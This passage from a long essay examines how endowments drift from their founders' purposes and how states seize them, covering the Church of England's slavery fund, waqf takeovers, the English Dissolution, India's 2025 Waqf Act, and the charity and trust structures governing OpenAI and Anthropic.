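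The relatives could fight the case only because they had seats on the board and a great deal of money. Their legal costs exceeded the original gift in nominal dollars, though they were much smaller after adjusting for inflation. Most families could not pay for six years of litigation over the purpose of a gift.

### The Church of England and slavery

The Church Commissioners manage an endowment that pays for about a fifth of the Church of England's spending. Part of it comes from Queen Anne's Bounty, which the queen set up in 1704 to supplement the incomes of poor clergy. In the eighteenth century the Bounty invested in the South Sea Company, which transported enslaved Africans to Spanish colonies. After commissioning research into these links, the Church of England (2023) announced that the Commissioners would commit £100 million over nine years to Project Spire, a programme of investment,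 research and engagement. In 2024 an independent group called this sum insufficient and set a target of £1 billion for a wider initiative (TAG24, *Church of England stresses "moral imperative" of reparations for slavery*).

Opponents say the money belongs to the parishes. In December 2025, 27 Conservative MPs and peers told the incoming Archbishop of Canterbury in a letter that the law required the Commissioners to use the endowment for parish ministry, church buildings and historic records. They warned that universities and museums would face pressure to follow. Some critics also dispute the history. The Christian Today opinion piece *Project Spire and the Church of England's new doctrine of inherited guilt* points out that the Bounty held South Sea annuities as well as shares, and that the annuities paid interest on government debt, not profits from the slave trade.

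In the Church of England's *Learning from the past, to invest in a better future*, the Commissioners compare the £100 million with the £3.6 billion that they plan to distribute to the Church over the same nine years. The £100 million is under 3% of that sum, and none of it comes from parish collections. The historian Alan Lester defends the plan in *كنيسة إنكلترا و"مشروع سباير"*, an article in the London-based Arabic newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed. He argues that each generation, along with an institution's wealth, inherits responsibility for how earlier generations acted. In his view, it does not matter how much the Bounty earned, because it knowingly invested in a company that traded in people and hoped to make money.

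This argument supports a duty to make amends, but it leaves open whether the Commissioners may use this money to do so. The Charity Commission told the newspaper that it had already advised the Commissioners that such a fund would fall outside their charitable purposes. They are therefore considering a separate charity with its own purposes. If they justified giving it the money as a moral obligation, they might need the regulator's consent. The regulator would check that the trustees had decided reasonably and within the law, not whether they were morally right.

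Christian Today's *Church of England moving forward with slavery reparations fund despite legal challenge* reports that by July 2026 the Commissioners had spent £1.15 million on research, legal advice and consultation, and that a legal challenge had delayed their application to register the new charity. The Bishop of Norwich told the Church's governing assembly that the Commissioners had not abandoned the project. A churchwarden, Bijan Omrani, and a rector, Jamie Franklin, have asked the Charity Commission for permission to take the matter to court, according to Christian Today's *Church warden and rector lead legal challenge*.

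The Ford trustees never had to ask whether their grants served the public welfare. The Commissioners' purposes were specific enough for a regulator to find that a plan lay outside them, so the Commissioners had to request openly a change they might otherwise have made quietly. The new fund may not have the same protection. In a paper for its assembly, the Church of England (2024) describes a perpetual endowment that "aims to bring about justice for all," which future trustees could interpret to mean almost anything.

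### How common drift is

The evidence on drift consists almost entirely of cases like these, and people on each side choose the cases that suit them. Joyce writes that most American foundations have ignored their donors' purposes, while Fleishman writes that many of the largest and most admired have not departed from them at all, but neither gives a count.

A proper measurement of drift would start from a random sample of endowments, including dull and defunct ones. Readers who did not know the date of each grant would judge how well it fitted the founder's own words. This method would fail for foundations like Ford, because every grant would fit. It would work best where the founder specified something countable, such as free places for poor boys or graduates in government jobs. Trustees of those endowments also have the least room to drift, so a study of them would probably understate the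 problem.

### Betrayal or repair

People who see drift as betrayal start from the owner's right to dispose of property. Joyce, who ran the conservative Bradley Foundation, believes that donors will stop giving if they expect others to use their money to oppose everything they valued. Higgins adds that donors with different obsessions support causes everyone else neglects, whereas trustees who follow current fashion all support the same ones. Higgins's argument does not depend on the dead having rights, so objections to control by the dead do not refute it.

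Inside Philanthropy's "In Defense of the Forever Foundation" welcomes drift as a correction. It praises the Ford, Rockefeller, Carnegie and Kellogg foundations for moving from their Gilded Age roots towards progressive causes, and argues that they can now balance the power of living billionaires. It also concedes that whether this is a benefit depends on a person's views. This weakens the argument, because the freedom that let trustees move in a direction the writer likes would also let them move in the opposite one. Joyce makes a similar point to his fellow conservatives, who he thinks are wrong to assume that institutions always move to the left.

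Both sides mostly argue about the donor. The absent beneficiaries have their own interests, which may conflict with either side's. A poor family in the imaginary parish might be glad to get training instead of bread, but would lose if the money went to researchers, however much the founder or the public admired the research. A useful test of any change is whether the people the endowment was meant to serve still benefit.

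### Ending on a fixed date

To avoid the problem, Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, required his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He thought that trustees of perpetual funds grow more anxious to conserve money than to use it. The fund, which helped build thousands of schools for Black children in the American South, closed in 1948, 16 years after his death. Henry Ford II's resignation persuaded John Olin, a conservative industrialist, to set a limit too, and he told his trustees to spend his foundation's assets within their working lives.

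Higgins wants the law to require something similar of most foundations. She mentions a limit of 20 years after the donor's death, or the 90 to 100 years that the old rule against perpetuities allowed private trusts, perhaps with a review every 25 years. She would exempt narrowly defined charities with specific beneficiaries. Joyce replies that foundations can go wrong within months, and that some donors have lost control while still alive. He adds that under a limit of about 90 years, a bad foundation could do harm for most of its life and then pass its money to like-minded institutions. Higgins had anticipated the last objection and proposed rules on where a closing foundation may send its money.

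The length of the limit matters a great deal. If a fund earns 5% a year after inflation and costs, $100 can pay $5 a year for ever. If the trustees spend the capital as well, the same $100 pays about:

| Fund closes after | Yearly payment | Gain over a perpetual fund |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | $7.10 | 42% |
| 50 years | $5.48 | 10% |
| 90 years | $5.06 | 1% |

A 90-year limit thus gives today's beneficiaries almost nothing extra and leaves nothing for those who come after it expires. It also allows time for nine generations of trustees, and if each preserved 95% of the purpose it inherited, 63% would remain at the end. A 25-year limit is a much better remedy because many of the trustees will have known the founder and the purpose has less time to go out of date. Trustees also have less reason to hoard, although Ghadamian argues that spending down does not remove the conflict between preserving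 capital and pursuing the mission.

A closing date replaces the risk of drift with the certainty that the help will end, including payments to families who live on the income. Inside Philanthropy calculates that the Fords left the equivalent of about $4 billion, and that the foundation has since given away well over $50 billion in today's money and still has about $16 billion. Ford and Walker put the grants at some $80 billion. Both figures exaggerate the advantage of permanence, since money spent in 1950 would also have had decades to do good, but the advantage is real where the need continues. Rosenwald's answer was that if a need is clear, later generations will pay to meet it. That is a reasonable hope for a cause with many supporters, but not for people who depend on an endowment because nobody else has provided for them.

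## How rulers and states take endowments over

A government may close an endowment whose founder set no closing date. Rulers have taken over endowments in Muslim, Catholic and Protestant countries, often in similar circumstances. The endowments have built up untaxed property, their managers have lost public respect, the state needs money or wants to run the services they provide, and the endowments' defenders are too weak to resist.

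### Why endowments become targets

Endowed property usually pays less tax than other property and rarely returns to the market. Suppose a treasury needs a tenth of all the rents in the country. If a tenth of the land is exempt, the treasury must take 11% of the rents from the rest. If a third is exempt, it must take 15%, and if half is exempt, 20%. Taxpayers therefore gain from a takeover even if they don't object to the endowments. Many waqfs paid reduced taxes rather than none, so the extra tax on other land was smaller than in this example, but it still grew with the waqfs' share of the land.

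Taxpayers may accept the burden as long as they believe that the income does good. Hurrem Sultan meant her kitchen in Jerusalem for the poor and for devout Muslims who lived near the holy places, and almost any Muslim in the city could claim to be one or the other. By the eighteenth century, Kuran writes, some of the city's richest families drew income from the foundation, and an Ottoman governor had got himself on the payroll and used it to reward his supporters. The government in Istanbul repeatedly removed people from the payroll, apparently because it feared that the corruption would discredit Ottoman rule. But it also liked to please provincial notables, and the managers soon resumed adding them.

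In 1630 Koçi Bey, an adviser at the Ottoman palace, urged the sultan to take over most waqfs and abolish family waqfs. He argued that most of them obeyed only the letter of the sacred law and existed to preserve family fortunes. Later sultans gradually acted on his advice. They had a financial motive, but his argument let them act without attacking charity or religion.

### Why Mehmed II's seizures failed

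Six Mamluk rulers of Egypt tried to seize major waqfs before 1517. The judges they faced were religious scholars, who lived largely on stipends from waqfs, so a judge who resisted was defending his profession's income as well as the law.

In the 1470s the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II seized scores of waqfs to pay for his army and an unusually large building programme, and turned hundreds of their villages into state property. The people who lost out were numerous and angry enough to influence the struggle for the throne after he died in 1481. His son Bayezid II won and gave the land back.

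Bayezid could restore the waqfs because the state still controlled the villages. His father had mostly granted their revenues to cavalrymen in return for service, and a sultan could withdraw such grants. A rival for the throne could therefore keep a promise to restore the waqfs.

After the Ottomans conquered Egypt, they put judges loyal to them in charge of all waqfs and required each waqf to prove its legitimacy with documents. The treasury claimed substantial properties whose papers failed the test, while officials publicly confirmed the waqfs that passed. According to Kuran, states usually justified seizing waqfs by arguing that the founder had never owned the property. This was sometimes true, since officials did endow land they had taken from the state. But a waqf could also fail because somebody had lost an old deed.

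### Why the nineteenth-century takeovers lasted

When Greece broke away from the Ottoman Empire, its new government expropriated waqf land, which covered about a third of the country according to an estimate for 1829. The new rulers had just fought a war against the state that protected the waqfs, and they had no obligations to its judges. Many of the Muslims who had benefited from the waqfs had fled or died.

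Egypt's government nationalised all waqf land in 1812 but still let people found new waqfs. Within decades, huge new endowments were again reducing the state's revenue. In the 1860s the government ordered that the income of all charitable waqfs go into a common treasury, and it could spend this money as it saw fit.

The Ottoman government also took control of waqf income. It had created a ministry for waqfs in 1826, and under the reforms that began in 1839 it attached all the empire's waqfs to that ministry. Officials could now use one waqf's surplus to support another, which static perpetuity had usually prevented. But they also spent waqf money on imperial parades, new palaces, streetcars and repayments of foreign debt. Thousands of families lost income they had treated as their own.

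The new municipalities took over services from waqfs and could also take waqf property if they paid compensation. This made it easier to widen roads through districts where waqfs owned much of the land. It also let well-connected people, including European residents, acquire property that had been closed to them.

These takeovers lasted partly because public respect for waqfs had fallen since Mehmed's time. Governments were also beginning to provide services themselves, so a takeover no longer seemed to leave people without water or poor relief. Some reformers wanted to weaken the clergy as well as raise money. Once a ministry collected the rents, scholars depended on it for their stipends, and each step towards central control left them less able to resist the next.

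European governments encouraged the change because they wanted Ottoman debts repaid, and because their citizens could not seize endowed property from a borrower who defaulted. Force also mattered. Muhammad Ali, who ruled Egypt in 1812, had massacred the leading Mamluks the year before, and he might have taken over even popular endowments. These changes all came within a few decades, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

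Kuran thinks reformers exaggerated how inefficient the waqfs were and overlooked the faults of their own ministries, where officials embezzled at every level. Governments could have taxed income from family waqfs like other private income, with relief in proportion to the services the waqfs provided. That would have dealt with the loss of revenue without destroying the endowments. He concedes that the reformers may have had few options, because no religious scholar had proposed a workable plan.

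### Henry VIII and the monasteries

In 1534 Henry VIII made himself head of the English Church and claimed the taxes that the clergy had been paying to the Pope. To find out how much the taxes were worth, he ordered an assessment of the income of all church property, the *Valor Ecclesiasticus* of 1535. When he later decided to take the monasteries, he already had a list of their manors and what each one earned.

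The king's agents also collected reports of scandal in the monasteries. In 1536 Parliament passed an act that closed the smaller houses because their monks lived sinfully, but praised the larger ones. By 1540 the king had taken the larger ones too, which suggests that sin was not the main reason. A large rebellion broke out in the north in 1536. Henry made promises to get the rebels to go home, then executed their leaders.

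Many monks gave up their monasteries peacefully, in part because Henry VIII offered them pensions, with large ones for abbots who cooperated. The monks were the only people with legal authority to defend the endowments, and they had been living on them. The poor who had received bread at the monastery gate got no pension. Neither they nor the dead founders, for whose souls the monks had promised to pray, could refuse the king's offer. In 1547 the government of Henry's son, Edward VI, abolished the chantries.

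Henry first planned to keep the land and live on the rents, but he soon sold most of it to pay for a war with France. The usual price was twenty years' income, so a manor that earned £10 a year sold for £200. The buyers included many of the bailiffs who had collected the monks' rents and the stewards who had represented the monasteries in business.

The sales protected the takeover from reversal because they gave thousands of English families, whatever their religion, a reason to defend the Dissolution. Mehmed's villages, by contrast, had stayed under the sultan's control. Mary I, Henry's Catholic daughter, restored the Pope's authority in 1554, but the landowners in her Parliament agreed only after the Pope's representative promised to let them keep their monastic estates.

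### What happened to monastic land afterwards

Economists have used the Dissolution to study what happens when land returns to the market. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2015), in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, digitised the *Valor* and identified which of about 15,000 parishes contained a manor owned by a monastery. They compared these parishes, about a third of the total, with the rest, before and after the Dissolution.

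The comparison would be misleading if monasteries had owned the best land, but the researchers argue that they did not, because most monasteries received their land from Norman lords in the two centuries after 1066. William the Conqueror had scattered each lord's estates around the country so that none could easily raise an army in one place. The Domesday Book, a survey of 1086, shows that manors that passed to monasteries after the conquest had not been noticeably richer or poorer than others beforehand. Tax records from before the Dissolution also show monastic and other parishes developing along similar lines.

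Centuries later, the former monastic parishes were ahead:

| Outcome | Former monastic parishes compared with others |
|---|---|
| Home to gentry (landowners below the nobility), 1700 | 35% more likely |
| Catholics, 1767 | 33% fewer |
| Employment in farming, 1831 | 15% lower |
| Employment in trade and handicrafts, 1831 | 13% higher |
| Has a textile mill, 1838 | 1 percentage point more likely, against an average of 4% |

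They also had more agricultural patents, more enclosure of common land and higher wheat yields. The effect on mills is about a quarter of the average.

Heldring and colleagues attribute this at least as much to the tenants' leases as to the fact that buyers could sell the land and monks could not. After the Black Death killed much of the workforce, many lay landlords had to grant leases called copyholds of inheritance, which fixed a family's rent for ever. The monasteries bargained harder and granted shorter leases. Only 13% of 2,136 monastic tenancies in surviving records were copyholds of inheritance, and the researchers estimate that these were almost 70% less common on monastic land than on other land. The new owners of monastic land could therefore change tenants, rents and crops more easily.

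A perpetual endowment had therefore kept its land out of a more harmful perpetual arrangement, the perpetual copyhold. The copyhold tenant kept whatever income remained after the fixed rent, much as the manager did in an endowment that paid fixed stipends. Because the tenant could not sell his improvements when he left, he invested too little and stayed too long. The landlord had no reason to invest either, because he could not raise the rent.

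The study compares places within England, so it does not show how much richer the Dissolution made the country, since some of the gentry and mills in monastic parishes might otherwise have been elsewhere. It also does not measure what the poor lost when the monasteries closed, and the mills of 1838 came too late to help people who went hungry in 1540. The study gives good grounds for letting endowments sell land and change leases, as istibdal sometimes allowed, but much weaker grounds for seizing endowments.

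The study's introduction puts the monasteries' share of England's land at about a third, but its historical account includes cathedrals and parish churches in that figure, so the monasteries' own share was smaller.

### France in 1789

In 1789 interest on the national debt took about half of the French state's spending. The Catholic Church held perhaps 6% to 10% of the land and collected tithes, a tax on harvests. In October, Talleyrand, a bishop who sat in the new National Assembly, proposed that the state take the Church's property. He argued that the clergy were not owners like other people, because donors had given the property to pay for services, so the nation could take it if it paid for those services. Opponents replied that donors had given the property to particular churches and monasteries, not to the clergy as a body or to the nation, and that no owner would be safe if the Assembly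 could take it.

On 2 November the Assembly voted by 510 to 346 to put church property at the nation's disposal. In return the state would pay for worship, the clergy and the relief of the poor. It promised every parish priest at least 1,200 livres a year.

That promise divided the church's defenders. In many parishes a distant monastery or cathedral chapter received the tithes, paid the priest who did the work a fixed stipend, most recently 700 livres, and kept the rest. A poor priest could therefore expect to gain when the state took the monastery's or chapter's property.

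The Assembly issued notes called *assignats*, which holders could use to buy the confiscated land. Its successors printed far too many, and by 1796 the notes had lost almost all their value. In 1794 the revolutionary government ended Talleyrand's bargain after about five years. It stopped paying the clergy and also nationalized the property of hospitals and charities. Two years later a new government returned the hospitals' unsold property. The state had replaced income-earning property with a promise that depended on the budget and that priests and patients could not enforce.

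In France, as in England, the takeover of church land became permanent because the land had been sold. When Napoleon made peace with the Pope in 1801, the Pope agreed not to disturb the buyers, and the state agreed to pay the clergy again. The restored monarchy confirmed the sales in 1814.

### Taxing university endowments

A government can also take part of an endowment's income each year and leave the managers in charge. In 2017 the United States Congress put a 1.4% tax on the net investment income of private universities with at least 500 students and $500,000 of assets per student. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to raise the top rate to 21%. President Trump signed the final law that July, with rates below 21% that apply to tax years starting after 2025.

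The last column shows the yearly cost to a fund that earns 7% before inflation, if the tax applies to all of that return.

| Assets per student | Rate under the 2017 law | Rate under the 2025 law | Yearly cost under the 2025 law, as a share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.10% |
| $750,000 to $2 million | 1.4% | 4% | 0.28% |
| Over $2 million | 1.4% | 8% | 0.56% |

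The tax works like an increase in management costs. A fund in the top band that could have paid out 4.5% a year forever must now cut its payout by 12%, to about 3.9%, or lose 43% of its real value in a century. The true cost is somewhat lower because the tax generally falls on gains only when the university sells an investment. However, the tax also falls on the part of the return that only makes up for inflation, which raises the cost.

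Supporters of the tax say that the richest universities have built up huge untaxed funds while raising their fees. The universities reply that the income pays for scholarships and research. Both can be right, since an endowment can help poor students and still be larger than the university needs. But the tax rate depends on assets per student, not on how well a university uses its money. A university that gives generous scholarships pays the same rate as an equally rich one that hoards, unless it reduces its assets per student by spending more or admitting more students.

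The 2025 law also raised the minimum size to 3,000 tuition-paying students, which exempted several small, rich colleges that had been paying the tax, such as Amherst and Williams. Politics probably shaped the rates as well, because relations between the Trump administration and the leading universities were very bad that year.

Small taxes of this kind do not always grow into large ones. The top rate for universities rose almost sixfold in eight years, but Congress has cut a similar tax on private foundations, in place since 1969, from 4% to 1.39%. The dollar thresholds for universities do not rise with inflation, however, so a university whose endowment of $750,000 per student grew only with 3% inflation would reach the top band in about 33 years.

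### India's Waqf (Amendment) Act

India has about 870,000 registered waqf properties, most of them under state waqf boards. In 2006 a government committee under a retired judge, Rajinder Sachar, estimated that the country's waqf properties were worth 1.2 trillion rupees but earned only 1.63 billion a year, or 0.14%. It thought they could earn 10%. Even if that was optimistic, the mosques, schools and poor families that the waqfs supported were losing most of what they might have received. The committee also listed hundreds of waqf properties that government bodies were occupying.

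India's Parliament amended the country's waqf law in April 2025, and the Ministry of Minority Affairs (2025) brought the changes into force on 8 April. *The Waqf (Amendment) Act, 2025* (Ministry of Law and Justice, 2025) changes who can found a waqf, how a waqf's existence is proved and who decides disputes.

A founder must own the property and show that he has practised Islam for at least five years. He needs a written deed, although a spoken declaration used to be enough. A family waqf may no longer deprive heirs, including women, of their inheritance.

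Managers of registered waqfs had six months to enter the waqfs' details on a central government portal, and a tribunal could allow up to six more. The details include boundaries, occupiers, income, expenses, the manager's salary and the deed, if one survives. A manager who fails to file them can go to prison for up to six months. A waqf that has never registered generally cannot sue to enforce its rights after the first six months, unless a court accepts its reason for the delay.

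The Act also ends "waqf by user", under which a property could become a waqf through long religious use without a deed. About 400,000 of the listed properties were in this category, many of them old mosques and graveyards. Those already registered keep their status unless they are disputed or belong to the government.

When the government claims a property, the state appoints an officer to decide the claim and correct the land records. The final text of the Act requires an officer ranked above the collector, who heads a district's administration, though newspapers usually describe the officer as the collector. Until the officer reports, the property does not count as a waqf, and the Act sets no deadline for the report. An official could therefore suspend a waqf's status by opening an inquiry.

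These provisions are harsher together. The Act ends waqfs' exemption from India's ordinary time limits on claims over waqf land. Someone who occupies land openly for twelve years can usually keep it if the owner does not sue. The managers of an unregistered graveyard could therefore lose the right to sue while the twelve years ran in the occupier's favour.

Other provisions should help beneficiaries. Auditors' reports will be public, the government can order special audits, and anyone who loses in a waqf tribunal can now appeal to a high court. Waqfs will pay their boards at most 5% of their income, down from 7%. But the Act softened the punishment for people who sell or occupy waqf land without permission, which is hard to reconcile with its stated aim of protecting that land.

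### The arguments and the Supreme Court

The government says that the Act will make managers more accountable and stop people from encroaching on waqf land or losing its records. It also says that officials can reduce the courts' work by ruling on title first, and that non-Muslim board members will provide a check. It defends the five-year rule as a safeguard against opportunistic conversions.

Opponents say that the five-year rule is arbitrary, that only courts and tribunals should decide who owns land, and that Muslims have a constitutional right to run their own institutions. A critique in The India Forum (2025), a journal of commentary, calls the section on government property one of the Act's most disturbing parts. Under that section, an officer of the state would decide whether the state owned the land.

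The old law had a similar defect. It gave the first decision on whether a property was a waqf to a waqf board, which had an interest in finding that it was. The Act abolished that power. Parliament could have given these decisions to an independent tribunal, but it gave them to the government instead, at least where the government itself claimed the land.

In an interim order on 15 September 2025, two Supreme Court judges refused to suspend the whole Act because courts presume that laws are constitutional, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court declines to stay Waqf Act but halts key clauses*. But they suspended the officer's power to decide title, which they found arbitrary on first examination. Until the tribunals and high courts decide, a waqf keeps its status and its manager may not give anyone else rights in the property. The judges also suspended the five-year rule until governments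 make rules for testing it.

The order kept in force compulsory registration, the end of waqf by user and the new time limits. The judges noted that Indian law had required waqfs to register since 1923. That is a fair answer to managers who had ignored the duty for decades, but a poor congregation with a centuries-old graveyard may have no deed to file. By the portal's deadline in December 2025, managers had started entries for roughly 517,000 properties, and officials had approved about 217,000.

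The court also limited non-Muslims to three of the eleven seats on each state's supervising board and four of the 22 on the Central Waqf Council, which advises the national government. The Act requires at least two non-Muslims on each state board, not counting officials who sit by virtue of their post. It reserves only four seats for Muslims, so non-Muslims could have held the other seven.

The requirement for at least two non-Muslim members caused a dispute in Kerala. In July 2026 the state's high court found that the Kerala board appeared to break the Act because it had no non-Muslim members. The court barred the board from taking major decisions or making capital investments without the court's permission, and placed it under a senior state official's supervision. Saxena (2026), in *SC Deletes HC Direction On Supervision Of Kerala Waqf Board*, reports that on 21 July the Supreme Court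 removed the official's supervision as unnecessary, because the board already needed the high court's permission. The judges expressed no opinion on whether the board was lawful and asked the high court to decide quickly.

The Supreme Court has not yet ruled on the Act itself. Business Standard's *SC defers pleas challenging Waqf Amendment Act validity to January 2027* (2026) reports that in November 2026 two judges told the parties to finish their written arguments by 31 December and set the hearing for 21 January 2027. The court had treated five petitions as the lead cases and another 135 as applications attached to them, but it has now let those applicants file their own petitions. By the hearing, the interim order will have been in force for sixteen months. It prevents waqfs from losing their status on an officer's decision alone, but unregistered waqfs still have to persuade a court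 to hear their cases.

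## Charities and trusts with a stake in AI companies

A charity controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a trust elects directors of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The beneficiary of both arrangements is humanity as a whole, which cannot supervise anyone, whereas a congregation in India can at least notice when somebody takes over its graveyard.

### OpenAI's charity and its company

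Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. A federal judge's January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), also quotes the founders' aim to "open source technology for the public benefit" and their promise that OpenAI would not exist for anyone's private gain.

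By 2017 OpenAI's founders doubted that donations could pay for the AI they wanted to build. In March 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit company under its control, then moved nearly all its intellectual property and all its employees there. Investors and employees could receive profits up to a cap. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. The charity's main assets were now a claim on the company and the power to run it.

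In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control of the company. A group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. But it dropped the proposal to end the charity's control under pressure from the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

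In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26% of the company, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reports that Microsoft received 27%.

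### What the attorneys general obtained

Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, the attorney general at the time, answered to the voters of a state with about a million people. She reviewed the recapitalization plan for more than a year with the help of an independent financial adviser, then agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, set out similar terms in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

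The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the company from releasing a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a director of the company. The company must also give the Foundation the technology, research and staff time it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation decides.

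California's terms also address the shortage of staff that weakens most supervision of charities. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and Foundation directors twice a year. If the Foundation wants to approve a major change, it must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review it.

Senator Chris Coons of Delaware welcomed his state's agreement with OpenAI, saying it kept a nonprofit focused on "Americans' best interests" in control and gave the company the flexibility to compete (*Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). The charity's stated beneficiaries include everyone, not only Americans. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

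Weissman overstates his case, since the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023. But most employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The power to dismiss a manager is of little use if the staff and investors would leave with him. The safety committee's power may be easier to exercise, because the committee can hold back one model without risking the whole company.

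The California memorandum does not define a safety and security issue, which leaves a gap in the rule about safety. For example, when deciding whether to add a feature that keeps lonely teenagers talking to a chatbot for longer, the company's directors must ignore profits if they call it a safety question but may weigh them if they call it a product decision.

The memorandum also discusses California at length. It begins with the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state, and its first commitment is to keep the headquarters there. Bonta had good reason to want this, as did the attorney general who defended the chocolate factory in Hershey, but most of OpenAI's beneficiaries do not live in California.

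### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk donated about $38 million to OpenAI between 2016 and 2020. He left its board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, and later added Microsoft as a defendant. His main claim was breach of charitable trust, alleging that the defendants had accepted his money for a particular charitable purpose and used it for something else.

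A donation for a hospital's general purposes does not create a charitable trust, but a donation for medical research there can. Musk said he had attached two conditions to his donations to OpenAI, that it remain a nonprofit and that it share its technology openly. OpenAI said he had attached none.

The evidence on whether a trust existed was mixed. In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay", and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Two months later Brockman wrote in his private notes that he could not say he was committed to it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a for-profit company with a social mission). But Musk had also proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and his co-founders testified that he had demanded control. In March 2025 Judge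 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust a "toss-up" and refused to halt the restructuring, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports.

Musk first had to show that he was entitled to sue. He asked California's attorney general to make him a relator, a private person who sues on the public's behalf with the attorney general's permission. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) informed the court that the attorney general had refused. OpenAI also argued that a donor could not enforce a charitable trust, especially a donor who had given through funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, which owned the money once he paid it in.

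Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026. She relied on a 1964 decision in which California's supreme court found no policy against "supplementing the Attorney General's power", and on the more recent trend towards letting founders sue. She added that if giving through an intermediary ended a donor's right to sue, many charitable trusts would be enforced much less effectively. She left for trial whether Musk had attached the conditions.

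Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment went to trial in Oakland that spring. According to Fortune (2026), he wanted up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, its nonprofit status restored, and Altman and Brockman removed. His lawyer compared the company to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos.

On 18 May, after less than two hours, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not consider whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk called the verdict a technicality, while OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called it a substantive finding that Musk had saved up his claims as a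 weapon against a competitor.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust, so he needed to show that he neither knew nor should have known about a breach before August 2021. He argued that the breach became clear only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. But OpenAI had announced the for-profit company in 2019, and in September 2020 Musk had written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The jurors gave no reasons, but that statement alone would have made his account hard to believe.

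Time limits on lawsuits are sensible, because people should not have to defend decisions for ever, but they work badly when a charity's purpose changes gradually. Each of OpenAI's steps was modest compared with its overall change between 2015 and 2023. A lawsuit over the first step would have looked hasty, but anyone who waited for the last step was late. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable property, but Attorney General Rob Bonta had already agreed not to oppose the restructuring.

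No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. Musk said he would appeal, but he normally cannot until the whole case is over, so he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the two claims. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reports that by August she had not ruled on his request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. She still has to deal with his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims, and has appointed a mediator for the entire dispute. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026) describes another antitrust suit by Musk's companies, due for trial in Texas in March 2027, which does not concern the charity.

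### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic said in September 2023 that the number would grow with time and with the money the company raised, and that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. They chose Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025.

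The lawyers who helped design the trust wanted to fix a weakness in public benefit corporations. Directors may consider the public, but only stockholders can elect them, so directors who put the public first may lose their seats. The trust lets people who gain nothing from the company's profits choose some of the directors.

Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement with its description, so outsiders could not read the exact terms on which board seats passed to the trust or what information the trustees could demand. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, argued on the forum LessWrong that outsiders could not rule out that the trust was powerless. Anthropic gave more detail than a company has to, but its description is the manager's own summary of the rules that bind it.

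### Four questions for both arrangements

If a company becomes enormously profitable, the party entitled to what is left after others are paid gains most. Under OpenAI's 2019 structure, that party was the charity. Investors had to receive a total that an OpenAI witness put at "north of $250 billion" before the charity shared in what remained. The table compares that arrangement with a 26% stake, assuming for simplicity that the cap was exactly $250 billion and that everything above it went to the charity.

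| Total paid out to all owners | Charity's share under the cap | Charity's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | nothing | $26 billion |
| $250 billion | nothing | $65 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |

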